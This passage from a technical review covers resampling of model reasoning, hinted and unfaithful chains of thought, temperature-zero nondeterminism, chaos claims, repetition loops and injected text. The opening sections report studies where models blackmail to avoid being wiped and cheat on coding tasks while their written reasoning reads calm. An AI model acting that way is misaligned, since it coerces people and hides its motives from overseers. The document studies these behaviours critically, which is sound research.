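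However, the average KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 is surprisingly low. Two sets of 100 runs from the same evenly split yes-or-no outcome would have an average divergence of about 0.01 by chance alone. The lower figure suggests that the calculation pooled many more runs, or that the outcome was already almost settled when most of these sentences appeared. If it was almost settled, nearly any sentence in the same position would have had little effect. In a separate test that partly answers this concern, Macar and colleagues inserted self-preservation statements at various points in the reasoning, and the blackmail rate hardly changed.

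All the base texts ended in blackmail, which also limits the result. In the earlier toy model, 60% of all runs begin with token A, but 93% of the runs that end in X do. A study of only those runs would rarely examine what happens after B. Similarly, the blackmail texts contain few sentences that led a model away from blackmail. Each estimate can still be accurate for the text it comes from, since the new continuations can end differently, but the averages do not describe the model's reasoning in general.

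The experiment suggests only that, in these texts, writing an explicit statement about survival did little to make blackmail more likely. It doesn't settle whether the threat of shutdown motivated the blackmail in some broader sense. The emails about the wipe remain in the prompt after the statement is removed, and the prompt also tells the model to consider what its situation means for its ability to pursue its goals. Testing the motive would require changing the emails. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and say it is not definitive.

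Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives a reason for this caution. In a similar scenario, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. Artificially strengthening a pattern of internal activity associated with desperation raised this rate, and strengthening one associated with calm lowered it. In separate coding tasks, the desperation pattern increased cheating, sometimes while the written reasoning still read as calm. An internal state can therefore affect a decision without producing a sentence that a researcher could remove.

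### Inserted sentences and sentences the model would write

Earlier studies often tested reasoning by inserting a handwritten sentence and checking whether the answer changed. Macar and colleagues suspected that this underestimates the influence of the text, because the model may treat a sentence that does not fit as a mistake or ignore it. They compared these edits with on-policy replacements, which the model writes itself. The model generates many candidate sentences at the chosen point, and the researchers keep those with the intended meaning.

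Each inserted sentence expressed one of six things that might discourage harmful behaviour: doubt, ethical concerns, possible consequences, an alternative, a question or a pause. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, or came from another model or from the same model in a different context. In the blackmail scenario and a related whistleblowing scenario, these off-policy sentences changed the outcome very little on average. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. Inserting sentences at random points gave a similar pattern to inserting them at points chosen for their importance.

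The researchers also examined the text just around each insertion, this time including maths problems:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: change of plan | Maths: no effect | Maths: change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26% | 64% | 26% | 71% | 24% | 50% |
| Handwritten | 25% | 65% | 14% | 79% | 9% | 65% |
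| Same model, other context | 28% | 62% | 18% | 78% | 23% | 49% |
| On-policy | 11% | 67% | 7% | 87% | 32% | 55% |

In the blackmail scenario, on-policy sentences changed the immediate plan only slightly more often than the others, although they affected the outcome much more. In maths, on-policy sentences were the most likely to have no immediate effect, and handwritten sentences changed the plan most often. The on-policy advantage therefore depends on the task, as Macar and colleagues acknowledge.

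The comparison also varies the wording of the inserted sentence, not just its source. A language model has no record of who wrote the text before it. If a handwritten sentence matched a sampled one token for token, every continuation would have the same probability after either one, so any difference between the two methods must come from the words themselves. One handwritten insertion was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." One sampled insertion, "However, that's speculative.", was a fitting reply to a far-fetched idea about getting hold of a passcode. Both express doubt, but the second is a more specific objection. To separate the effect of relevance from that of being on-policy, researchers would need handwritten sentences that fit the context equally well.

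In a 2026 conference presentation, Macar and colleagues suggested that the model disregards foreign sentences as "not me" or "not relevant". *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes the first explanation look doubtful. The models tested could only slightly detect edits to their reasoning, and did about as well with another model's reasoning as with their own. There is little sign that models reliably recognise their own writing, although a sentence can still disrupt a text without the model being able to report it.

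Models recover well from many edits to their reasoning. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took correct solutions from nine open models and inserted random characters, unrelated text, false facts or faulty steps, among other changes. The models usually still reached the right answer, especially the larger ones and when the edit came late, but some edits more than tripled the length of the reasoning. The test used only problems that every model had solved, which makes recovery more likely. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that models largely ignored a corrupted step on easy tasks but tended to follow it on hard ones, though a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model carried fewer errors forward overall.

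### Transplanting reasoning written under a hint

Information in a prompt can influence a model's answer even if the model never mentions it. For example, if a prompt adds that a professor thinks the answer is B, the model's reasoning may reach B without referring to the professor. Macar and colleagues used resampling to find where in the reasoning this influence enters.

They asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of runs giving the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose a reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They attached its first sentence to a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations, then repeated this with the first two sentences, the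 first three and so on. Because the new prompt contains no hint, any influence of the hint must come through the transplanted text.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the transplanted text grew longer, with no single branch point. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged" reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

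Some rise was inevitable because every chosen text ends with the hinted answer. The shape of the rise is more informative, but an average over 40 questions would look gradual even if each text contained one sudden jump at a different place. The individual curves that Macar and colleagues plotted for ten questions are therefore better evidence. With 100 continuations per point, chance alone can typically make neighbouring estimates differ by about 7 percentage points. The data can rule out very large jumps in those texts, but a smooth climb and a series of small steps would look much the same.

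*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* reports a follow-up that gave the same hinted texts to two smaller models. It also added a control, in which the models received reasoning that the original model had written without a hint and that led to the correct answer:

| Model that continues the text | Hinted answer, before and after the hinted text | Correct answer, before and after the correct text |
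|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 30% to 93% | 33% to 91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30% to 77% | 36% to 84% |

Both models followed correct reasoning about as readily as biased reasoning. The rising curve is therefore a general effect of transplanting an argument, not a distinctive sign of a hidden hint. Qwen3's initial preferences largely explained when it resisted a text. It tended to resist hinted reasoning on questions where it already favoured the correct answer, and vice versa. The follow-up also found duplicates in the source data, with 47 entries covering only 38 questions, so the original sample contains somewhat less independent evidence than its size suggests.

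Du and colleagues found a similar gradual pattern without using transplants. When Qwen3-1.7B reached a wrong answer, the probability of that answer had risen gradually in 59% of cases, while in 24% a single step produced at least half of the increase. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, report that reasoning models often move from passing guesses to a stable answer in a single step. However, they measured the answer the model would give if stopped partway. That answer can change suddenly while the eventual outcome hardly changes, as in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues.

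A strong hint can also settle the answer before the reasoning starts. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B a suggested verdict on each of 100 moral dilemmas and left the suggestion in place while resampling. The model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time. Only 15% of its responses contained a consequential step, compared with 58% without a suggestion. Macar and colleagues took their hints from a set that usually failed to change the answer, so gradual nudging may be typical of weaker hints.

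Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, provide separate evidence that an unmentioned hint can act through the written reasoning. They also sampled each question 128 times and estimated how often at least one of several hint-following responses would mention the hint. For one small Gemma model and the professor hint, the estimate was close to 90% with 16 responses. A mention rate of only 13% per response would produce this estimate if the rate were the same for every question. For hints hidden in the prompt's formatting, extra samples made little difference.

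### Fewer runs per text

Sampling 100 continuations from each of 144 sentences produces 14,400 continuations for one solution, or about 30 million tokens if they average half the length of the original. Macar and colleagues consider the amount of computation the main limitation of their approach, and they recommend using the approach for later analysis rather than for monitoring a model while it works.

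Their study of job applications uses a design that needs less compute. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job, based on a résumé with a name that suggested a Black or White man or woman. The researchers chose eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied and generated 500 reasoning texts for each résumé and name. They resampled only once from each sentence, then grouped similar sentences from different texts and averaged the change in the interview rate over each group. A single continuation gives almost no information about one sentence's effect, but the average over hundreds of similar sentences can be fairly precise. Unlike in the blackmail study, the researchers did not select the base texts by the decision they reached.

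Sentences noting that the question was only whether to interview the candidate had the clearest effect. They raised the interview rate for all eight résumés, by up to 7.5 points. Other effects were less consistent. Macar and colleagues report that remarks about overqualification discouraged an interview, yet "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the most favourable sentences for four of the résumés. Sentences that only stated the candidate's name had effects between −2.6 and +1.5 points, even though the analysis had replaced the name with a neutral one. Differences of one or two points in these results therefore deserve little weight.

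Sentences that favoured an interview appeared somewhat more often for one group than the other when Black women and White men were compared. The correlation between a sentence's effect and the difference in its frequency between the groups was 0.25. In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between these groups. This figure may be too high because it comes from a regression rather than from resampling, and a regression can treat a sentence as influential when it only states a decision the model has already reached.

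Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use a method called AttriCoT to estimate how much each part of a fixed text contributes to the probability of the parts that follow, without sampling new continuations. The number of passes through the model grows only in proportion to the number of parts, so the method is practical for long texts. But it explains only the text that the model wrote, so resampling is still needed to find out what the model would have written instead.

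## Runs that diverge at temperature zero

Repeated runs of one prompt often differ even at temperature zero, where they should be identical because the program always takes the most probable token.

The differences start with rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A language model computes its token scores from very long sums, so the last digits of the scores depend on the order too.

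Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, suggested that the order of additions varies with the timing of parallel calculations. Later that year, Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab disputed this common explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. When a graphics processor (GPU) repeats the same matrix multiplication, the results match to the last bit. The order changes with the number of users' requests that the server processes together, as a batch. In a large batch, each processor core can compute whole sums. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the program may split each sum between cores and add the partial results. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control.

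Most of these rounding differences have no effect on the text, because the top token has a clear lead. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a near-tie. After "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", a model assigns 0.500 to "eggs" and 0.499 to "butter". A tiny numerical change puts "butter" ahead, and the model then continues from a different word.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

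Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs, each 1,000 tokens long, produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were identical in all runs. At token 103, where the model states Feynman's birthplace, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The larger group must have split many more times after that.

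The 992-to-8 split shows how often the server's conditions favored each token, and a different load could have changed it. It does not estimate the model's probabilities. Rounding can reverse the order of two tokens only if they are almost equally probable, so runs sampled at temperature 1 would probably choose each about equally often.

The team then rewrote the GPU programs, called kernels, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these *batch-invariant* kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical, which is strong evidence that batch size caused the divergence. These kernels are slower. Generating 1,000 short texts with a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel.

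Other developers have built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another approach, LLM-42, which generates text, verifies it and rolls back when necessary. Its overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need determinism.

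Batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee the same text on different hardware or software. Changing the number format can also change the output. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, on identical hardware. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different outputs, depending on the model and benchmark.

### From different words to different answers

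The first split in the Feynman texts changed the wording without making either version wrong, since Queens is part of New York City. Researchers have to compare the final answers to find out whether rounding also changes outcomes.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The least stable was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, its results varied as follows:

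| Number format | Binary digits stored for the fraction | Standard deviation of accuracy | Standard deviation of answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 9.2 points | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 | 10 | 5.7 points | 5,990 tokens |
| FP32 | 23 | 0 | 0 |

A change of 9.2 points is fewer than three of the 30 problems. On MATH500, a larger maths benchmark, more than 90% of the BF16 answers diverged somewhere, yet the standard deviation of accuracy was about 1 point. Total accuracy can hide changes that cancel out, so it is better to compare the answers to each problem.

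Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, had Qwen2.5-7B answer 256 grade-school maths problems using ordinary greedy step-by-step reasoning. Changing the batch size from 16 to 8 altered 2.3% of the answers.

The same change altered 10% to 22% of the answers from three reasoning models that sampled their tokens. All 132 altered answers came from cases where at least one run hit a length limit, and none came from the 477 cases where both runs finished within the limits. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from cutting runs off at different points. But when Jones raised the limit on reasoning for one model, 17% of its sampled answers still changed, so the rate for completed reasoning remains uncertain.

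Yuan and colleagues also argue that 16-bit arithmetic makes sampled results less stable, so researchers need more runs, but their AIME data don't establish this. For the same DeepSeek model in BF16, the standard deviation of average accuracy across server configurations was 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 points with 64. If a model had an 86% chance of solving each problem, independent draws alone would produce standard deviations of about 1.6 and 0.8 points. Rounding may turn runs that share a random seed into separate draws without adding to the usual sampling error. It could still shift the average slightly, since *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that numerical noise changes the token probabilities.

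### What a claim of chaos requires

Some researchers describe this sensitivity as chaos. In the theory of dynamical systems, the usual test for chaos is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average rate at which two almost identical states move apart. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives the standard definition of the largest exponent:

λ = lim(t → ∞) lim(|δ(0)| → 0) (1/t) · ln(|δ(t)| / |δ(0)|)

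Here δ(0) is the initial difference between the states and δ(t) is the difference after t steps. If λ is positive, a tiny difference grows on average like e^(λt). With λ = 0.1 per token, a difference of 10^−7 reaches 1 after about 161 tokens. Halving the initial difference delays this by only 7 tokens.

The definition requires a difference that can be made arbitrarily small and a process that continues indefinitely. For the system to count as chaotic, its states must also stay within bounds and not settle into a repeating cycle. A single pair of runs that separates quickly does not establish chaos, because finite differences over a finite time need not grow at the rate λ (*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, 2026). In practice, researchers estimate λ as the slope of the logarithm of the distance plotted against time. *A Stable Measure of Chaos in Dynamical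 Systems using Persistent Homology* (2026) found that adding 2.5% noise to the paths could substantially lower this estimate.

### The evidence from hidden states and text

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) looked for chaos in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, using greedy decoding. They added random disturbances, about as small as the 16-bit arithmetic allowed, to the numbers that represent the prompt. They then compared the runs' hidden states (the model's internal numbers at each token) and the embeddings of the sentences it wrote.

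In about 90% of pairs, the runs at first chose identical tokens. The distance between their hidden states stayed small or shrank, which gave a negative exponent. Then one token differed, and the distance jumped and soon levelled off. Exponential growth curves generally fitted poorly. The sentence embeddings separated more smoothly, but each one combines many tokens, which blurs a sudden change. Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that discrete tokens prevent a robust overall estimate of the exponent. They suggest measuring the number of tokens before the first difference instead.

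Three sentence encoders gave similar results, so the general pattern did not depend on one measure of distance. In another test, the researchers limited how many previous tokens the model could attend to. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. With very short windows, they diverged almost at once. With medium windows, they stayed together because the disturbed prompt dropped out of range while the generated tokens were still identical. With long windows, they diverged after a delay. This is good evidence that attention carries the disturbance forward, but it doesn't show that the disturbance grows exponentially.

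The other evidence is less direct. Recurrence plots, which mark when a run returns close to an earlier state, contained short diagonal lines like those of known chaotic systems. The last-layer states were also estimated to fill far fewer dimensions than random vectors do. But text that returns to the same topics and sentence patterns might produce both results without exponential growth.

Jaca and colleagues also found, in this model and in Phi-4-mini, that attention and feed-forward layers can enlarge a disturbance within one pass through the model. That doesn't show that the disturbance grows from token to token. In the feedback loops that Jones studied, the largest possible growth in a single step was high in repeating loops as well as chaotic ones, because a disturbance rarely keeps pointing in the direction that grows fastest.

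### Why exponential growth is hard to establish

The smallest possible change to a text is one token, but the model's internal numbers can change by much less, down to the size at which rounding removes the change. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, changed the input to Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B in tiny steps. Most steps had no effect on the final hidden state, but a few made it jump. They also constructed a near-tie between two tokens and tested a fine grid of inputs around it. The winning token differed between neighbouring points about 16% of the time. This is extreme sensitivity within a single pass, at an input chosen for its near-tie, although they call it chaos.

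The growth rate of a disturbance is also hard to measure in finite runs because distances between states have an upper limit. A disturbance of 10^−4 can grow only about 10,000-fold before it levels off. If most of that growth happens at one token, there is no steady slope to measure.

A simpler explanation could also account for the pattern that Jaca and colleagues saw. Suppose the disturbance stays the same size and changes the text only when the gap between the top two tokens is smaller than the disturbance. If small gaps are spread evenly, halving the disturbance makes such near-ties half as common, so the runs stay together about twice as long. Under exponential growth with λ = 0.1, the same halving would keep them together only 7 tokens longer.

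The comparison of number formats by Yuan and colleagues provides a rough test. FP32 rounds about 65,000 times more finely than BF16. If errors grew at λ = 0.1, this would delay divergence by only about 111 tokens. Reasoning models often write thousands, so almost all the FP32 answers should still have diverged. On MATH500, only 2.2% did, compared with over 90% in BF16. This is evidence against steady growth at anything near that rate. However, 2.2% is also far more than the simpler explanation predicts, so disturbances may grow somewhat before they change a token.

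Jones found much clearer evidence of chaos in a system without discrete tokens. At each step, the program feeds back the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single chosen token. The prompt stays fixed and each new average replaces the last, so the context doesn't grow. A small Qwen model either settled into a repeating loop or wandered with a positive Lyapunov exponent, depending on the temperature and on a vector added to the model's internal state.

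Jones then ran 192 chaotic and 192 repeating loops twice each in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only the batch layout. The two runs separated in 190 of the chaotic loops, at about the time predicted from their exponents, but stayed together in 182 of the repeating loops. When the batch layout stayed the same, every repeat was identical to the last bit. Rounding errors can therefore grow exponentially when a language model's continuous output is fed back to it. But Jones stresses that this is a different system from ordinary text generation. As the temperature approaches zero, the loop becomes a greedy choice among a finite number of tokens, so it must eventually repeat.

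Joshi and colleagues use the word "chaos" more loosely, for the variability of sampled outputs. They distinguish three goals: producing identical outputs, keeping the distribution of outputs the same, and keeping the meaning the same. They argue that pursuing identical outputs can hide what a model can do. In their tests on reworded benchmark questions, a majority vote over ten samples usually kept more of a model's original accuracy than one greedy answer did. This is a reasonable argument against judging a model by a single greedy answer, though the voting itself may explain much of the gain. The argument doesn't apply to batch-invariant kernels, which can also make sampled runs repeatable if the random seed is fixed.

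### What an ensemble study needs to record

An ensemble of runs collected at temperature zero depends on the server as well as the model. In the Feynman experiment, no text made up more than 7.8% of the runs, so two randomly chosen runs differ at least 92% of the time. Researchers must therefore measure the stochastic floor even at temperature zero.

Server load can also create a false difference between two prompts. If a researcher runs the original prompt at night and an edited one at midday, near-ties between tokens may resolve differently in the two sets of runs even if the edit has no effect. Running the two prompts in random order over the same period avoids this.

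To let others separate numerical noise from the model's behaviour, a study should report:

- the exact model version, temperature, other sampling settings and random seeds
- the inference engine and its version, the number format, and the type and number of GPUs
- the batch size, whether other requests shared the server, and whether batch-invariant kernels were on

A seed alone is not enough to reproduce a run because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, it controls the random draws but not the arithmetic. Users of commercial services usually can't see the hardware or the batch size, but they can record the date and any system identifier the provider returns, and repeat the unchanged prompt throughout the study as a control.

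Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run. If enough computation is available, they prefer several sampled runs, reported with average accuracy, answer length and error bars. Sampling also suits most ensemble studies better because it draws from the model's probabilities, whereas at temperature zero the server's load can affect which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. Researchers who use a greedy base path to look for branch points should save its exact tokens and resample from those, since generating the path again may produce different text.

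## Loops when a model's text is fed back to it

Besides being sensitive to rounding, greedy decoding often makes a small model repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. Farid had GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, two small base models, continue 40 ordinary sentence openings greedily for 320 tokens. With each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended in an exact loop, typically about 22 tokens long. In one of them, GPT-2 wrote "He was a man of great wealth and power." over and over.

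Loops can form because each token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. They can also form across whole texts, when someone gives a model its own output to rewrite or continue. In both cases, a run may settle into a pattern, and researchers have measured how hard it is to break that pattern.

### How a repetition loop holds a run

As long as a run stays in a loop, its text is known in advance, so the scores at each position are fixed numbers. The run leaves when the sampling program draws a token other than the one that continues the loop. Suppose there is only one alternative, and its score is lower by a gap Δ. The chance of leaving at each step is then 1/(1 + e^(Δ/T)), and the average number of steps until the run leaves is

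1 + e^(Δ/T).

With a gap of 5, this is about 149 steps at temperature 1 and about 22,000 at temperature 0.5. Physicists use the same exponential for the time a randomly moving particle takes to escape a well, where the gap corresponds to the well's depth and the temperature to the strength of the motion. A real loop has many positions and many alternatives at each. At low temperatures, the smallest gap in the loop matters most because the run is most likely to leave there.

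The gap also grows as the loop continues. Each repetition adds another copy of the text to the context, which makes a further repetition more probable. In GPT-2, the median smallest gap was 0.36 in a loop's second cycle, 2.33 in its sixth and 3.63 in its twentieth. With one alternative and a temperature of 0.5, the chance of leaving the loop at that position would fall from about 1 in 3 to 1 in 107 and then 1 in 1,400.

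Whether a run is certain to leave eventually depends on how the gap grows. Farid proves results for three cases:

- If the gap grows by a fixed amount in every cycle, a run may stay in the loop forever at any temperature.
- If it grows with the logarithm of the number of cycles, a run may stay forever below some threshold temperature, but always leaves above it.
- If it levels off, every run leaves eventually, though this can take extremely long.

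The third pattern fitted best for 21 of 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of 37 Pythia loops, with the gap levelling off at around 4. A 320-token text holds only about 14 cycles of a typical loop, so the fits leave some doubt about individual cases. But a real model's scores are bounded, so the gap can't grow forever. These loops are therefore metastable under plain temperature sampling. The temperature at which half the runs escape depends on how many cycles they are given. For GPT-2, it was 0.67 with one cycle and 0.40 with 1,024.

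Top-p sampling can make a loop permanent. If the loop's own token has a probability above p at every position, top-p removes all the alternatives and the run cannot leave the loop. With p = 0.9, temperature 1 and a single alternative, this happens once the logit gap between the two tokens exceeds about 2.2 at every position. With more alternatives, the gap has to be larger.

Farid's main test of the exponential law is weaker than it looks. The gap recovered from the escape probabilities had a correlation of 0.997 with the measured gap, but both came from the same scores and the same sampling formula. Farid acknowledges that the law follows almost directly from that formula. Actual sampling provides a better check. In 128 sampled continuations per condition, the share of runs still in the loop was always within 7 percentage points of the calculated share. The formula doesn't imply that the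 gap grows, so its growth is a separate finding. Between the second and sixth cycles, the gap grew in all 36 GPT-2 loops and in 35 of the 37 Pythia loops.

### Between repetition and nonsense

Raising the temperature prevents loops but eventually produces nonsense. To find the usable range, Farid sampled 200-token continuations at 12 temperatures, without top-p. At a temperature of 0.3, 68% of GPT-2's texts ended in a loop, compared with 27% at 0.5 and 6% or less at 0.7.

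Farid then compared the texts with human writing, classing a text as repetitive if it reused more four-token sequences than 95% of human passages, and as incoherent if its average surprisal, calculated with a separate small model, was higher than that of 90% of human passages. The share of texts with neither fault peaked at a temperature of 0.8, at 82% for GPT-2 and 71% for Pythia-160M. It was below 25% at 0.6 and 0.9. No temperature avoided both faults for two of the 40 prompts with GPT-2 and five with Pythia.

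These measures don't show whether a text makes sense. Top-p would probably widen the range by removing improbable tokens at high temperatures. Larger Pythia models also had a wider range, but they were harder to get out of a loop once they entered one. The temperature at which half the runs escaped within 16 cycles rose from 0.43 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.64 for the one-billion-parameter model.

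A small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, failed differently on 18 school maths problems. At a temperature of 0.2, it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 texts reached the token limit. None of its texts contained an exact loop, so a search for exact repeats would have missed this behaviour, but an outcome map that groups similar sentences could detect it. The model solved 28% of the problems at 0.2, 61% at 0.6 and 22% at 1.0. With so few problems, the difference between 0.2 and 0.6 could be due to chance.

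Farid also tried three ways of breaking loops automatically in GPT-2:

- *Raising the temperature when a loop starts.* From a base temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of texts ending in a loop from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive.
- *Deleting the loop and resampling from its start, with its first token forbidden.* At a temperature of 0.5, this removed every exact loop, but 91% of the texts were still repetitive.
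- *Adjusting the temperature after every token.* Between 21% and 83% of the texts were coherent, depending on the test. Without the three prompts used for tuning, the best result was 82%, the same as at the best fixed temperature.

Farid's explanation is that these methods change the randomness but leave the cause of the repetition in the context. This explanation fits the first method better than the second, which deletes the repeated text. At a temperature of 0.5, most GPT-2 texts were looping or repetitive without any intervention, so text written after the deletion was likely to become repetitive again.

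### Rewriting a text again and again

When a model repeatedly rewrites its own output and sees only the latest version, the next version depends on the current text and not on earlier ones. A process with this property is a *Markov chain*, and here its states are whole texts. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) used this description in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* to study repeated rephrasing and repeated translation into another language and back.

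A *fixed point* is a text that the model returns unchanged. A *cycle* is a set of texts that repeat in a fixed order. Under greedy decoding, for example, Qwen2.5-7B rephrased "We begin with a prologue." as "We start with a prologue.", then changed it back, and kept alternating between the two. *Recurrence* means that an earlier text comes back. Greedy decoding always produces the same output from the same input, numerical noise aside, so once a text recurs exactly, the run repeats the same loop from then on. Under sampling, a text that comes back can be followed by a different text than before. The sampled equivalent of a cycle is a *recurrent class*, a set of texts that a run keeps revisiting and never leaves.

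Geng and colleagues took the first sentences of 450 documents (books, film scripts and news articles) and had four models rephrase each sentence 50 times. Under greedy decoding, runs typically reached a fixed point or a short cycle within a few steps. With sampling at temperature 0.7, runs kept producing new sentences for much longer.

Greedy runs must eventually repeat because there are only finitely many texts below a given length, but how soon they repeat is informative. If each text led to one chosen at random from N texts, the first repeat would come after about 1.25√N steps on average. For a million possible paraphrases, that is about 1,250 steps. A first repeat after five steps would be typical if there were only about 16 texts. Greedy rewriting therefore seems to use a tiny share of the possible paraphrases.

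Switching from greedy decoding to sampling changed the number of distinct sentences more than switching between two prompts did. Alternating between prompts produced more distinct sentences, but some still recurred, as some did when GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash took turns. Longer starting sentences usually led to more distinct versions, although the correlation ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o-mini on books to roughly zero for some models on film scripts.

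Individual sentences often recurred word for word within 50 rounds, but whole paragraphs seldom did. Whether a longer text counts as recurring therefore depends on the outcome map. Wang and colleagues found a two-round alternation in repeated paraphrasing, but they measured it by edit distance, so texts two rounds apart were similar, not necessarily identical.

The paraphrasing task may explain part of that alternation. A model told to reword a text is less likely to settle on a fixed point, and the simplest remaining pattern is to alternate between two versions. Wang and colleagues report that the cycles also appear in other tasks, so the instruction to paraphrase may not be the whole explanation.

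The runs lasted only 15 rounds, too few to distinguish a permanent cycle from one that eventually ends. If each rewrite had a 5% chance of permanently ending the alternation between two texts, 46% of runs would still be alternating after 15 rounds, but only 8% after 50.

Markov chain theory also limits how much a researcher can learn about a run's starting text from its later versions. If two ensembles start from different texts, the KL divergence between their distributions of versions can never increase from one round of rewriting to the next. It doesn't have to fall to zero, however. If the two starting texts lead to separate cycles, they lie in different basins, and the researcher can still tell which ensemble every later version came from.

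Sampled rewrites of a single sentence spread out into many different texts, while rewrites of many similar sentences can converge on a few. Geng and colleagues note that entropy may therefore rise or fall, depending on the model and the starting texts.

### Injecting text into a settled loop

If a settled loop is an attractor, a small disturbance should have no lasting effect. Kaplanski tested this mainly with gpt-4o-mini, an older small OpenAI model. In the main experiment, the model repeatedly continued a text, and the program kept the last 12,000 characters. At step 15 of 30, Kaplanski added a passage from late in another run of the same kind, so that it read like a plausible continuation. Kaplanski did 200 runs for each passage length. The outcome map assigned the last 4,000 characters of each text to one of 12 clusters.

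Kaplanski used three measures:

- *Raw switching* is the share of injected runs that end in a different cluster from an undisturbed partner.
- *Net switching* is raw switching minus the stochastic floor, which was 34.7%.
- *Persistent escape* is the share of runs that change cluster right after the injection and are still in that new cluster at the end.

| Injected tokens | Raw switching | Net switching | Persistent escape |
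|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 points | 7.0% |
| 80 | 57.5% | 22.8 points | 3.5% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

Three statistical methods give estimates of 36, 41 and 52 tokens for the dose at which raw switching reaches 50%. Kaplanski summarises this as about 40 tokens, or roughly two sentences. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 242 tokens, because the starting texts came from only five families of prompts. Undisturbed runs already disagree 35% of the time, so the injection accounts for only about 15 of the 50 percentage points.

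The content of the passage also mattered. In a smaller experiment with 50 runs per condition, the raw switching rate was 54% with text from another run, 24% with an unrelated encyclopaedia-style paragraph and 18% with random words. The last two rates are below the floor from the main experiment, which suggests that the floor differs between experiments.

Net switching can understate how much an injection changed the outcome distribution. Suppose undisturbed runs end in cluster A 78% of the time and in cluster B 22% of the time. Pairs of undisturbed runs then end in different clusters 34% of the time. If only 20% of injected runs end in A, pairs of one injected and one undisturbed run end in different clusters 67% of the time. Net switching is therefore 33 points, close to Kaplanski's largest value, although A's share has fallen by 58 points. Comparing the two outcome distributions would avoid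 this problem.

### Whether the change lasts

Of the 200 runs that received 400 tokens, 69 changed cluster immediately. By the end, 32 of these were still in the new cluster, 13 had returned to their starting cluster, and 24 had moved elsewhere. So 56 of the 200 runs (28%) changed cluster immediately and ended outside their starting cluster. Kaplanski's summary gives about 36% for this measure, which doesn't match these counts.

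Kaplanski attributes the low rates to the memory limit. The injected passage drops out of the text after 10 to 15 steps, and the run can then drift back. To test this, Kaplanski repeated the experiment with the full history, using 200 runs per dose up to 400 tokens and 100 runs above that:

| Injected tokens | Changed cluster immediately | Changed, and ended outside the starting cluster | Changed, and ended in the same new cluster |
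|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 31% | 18% |
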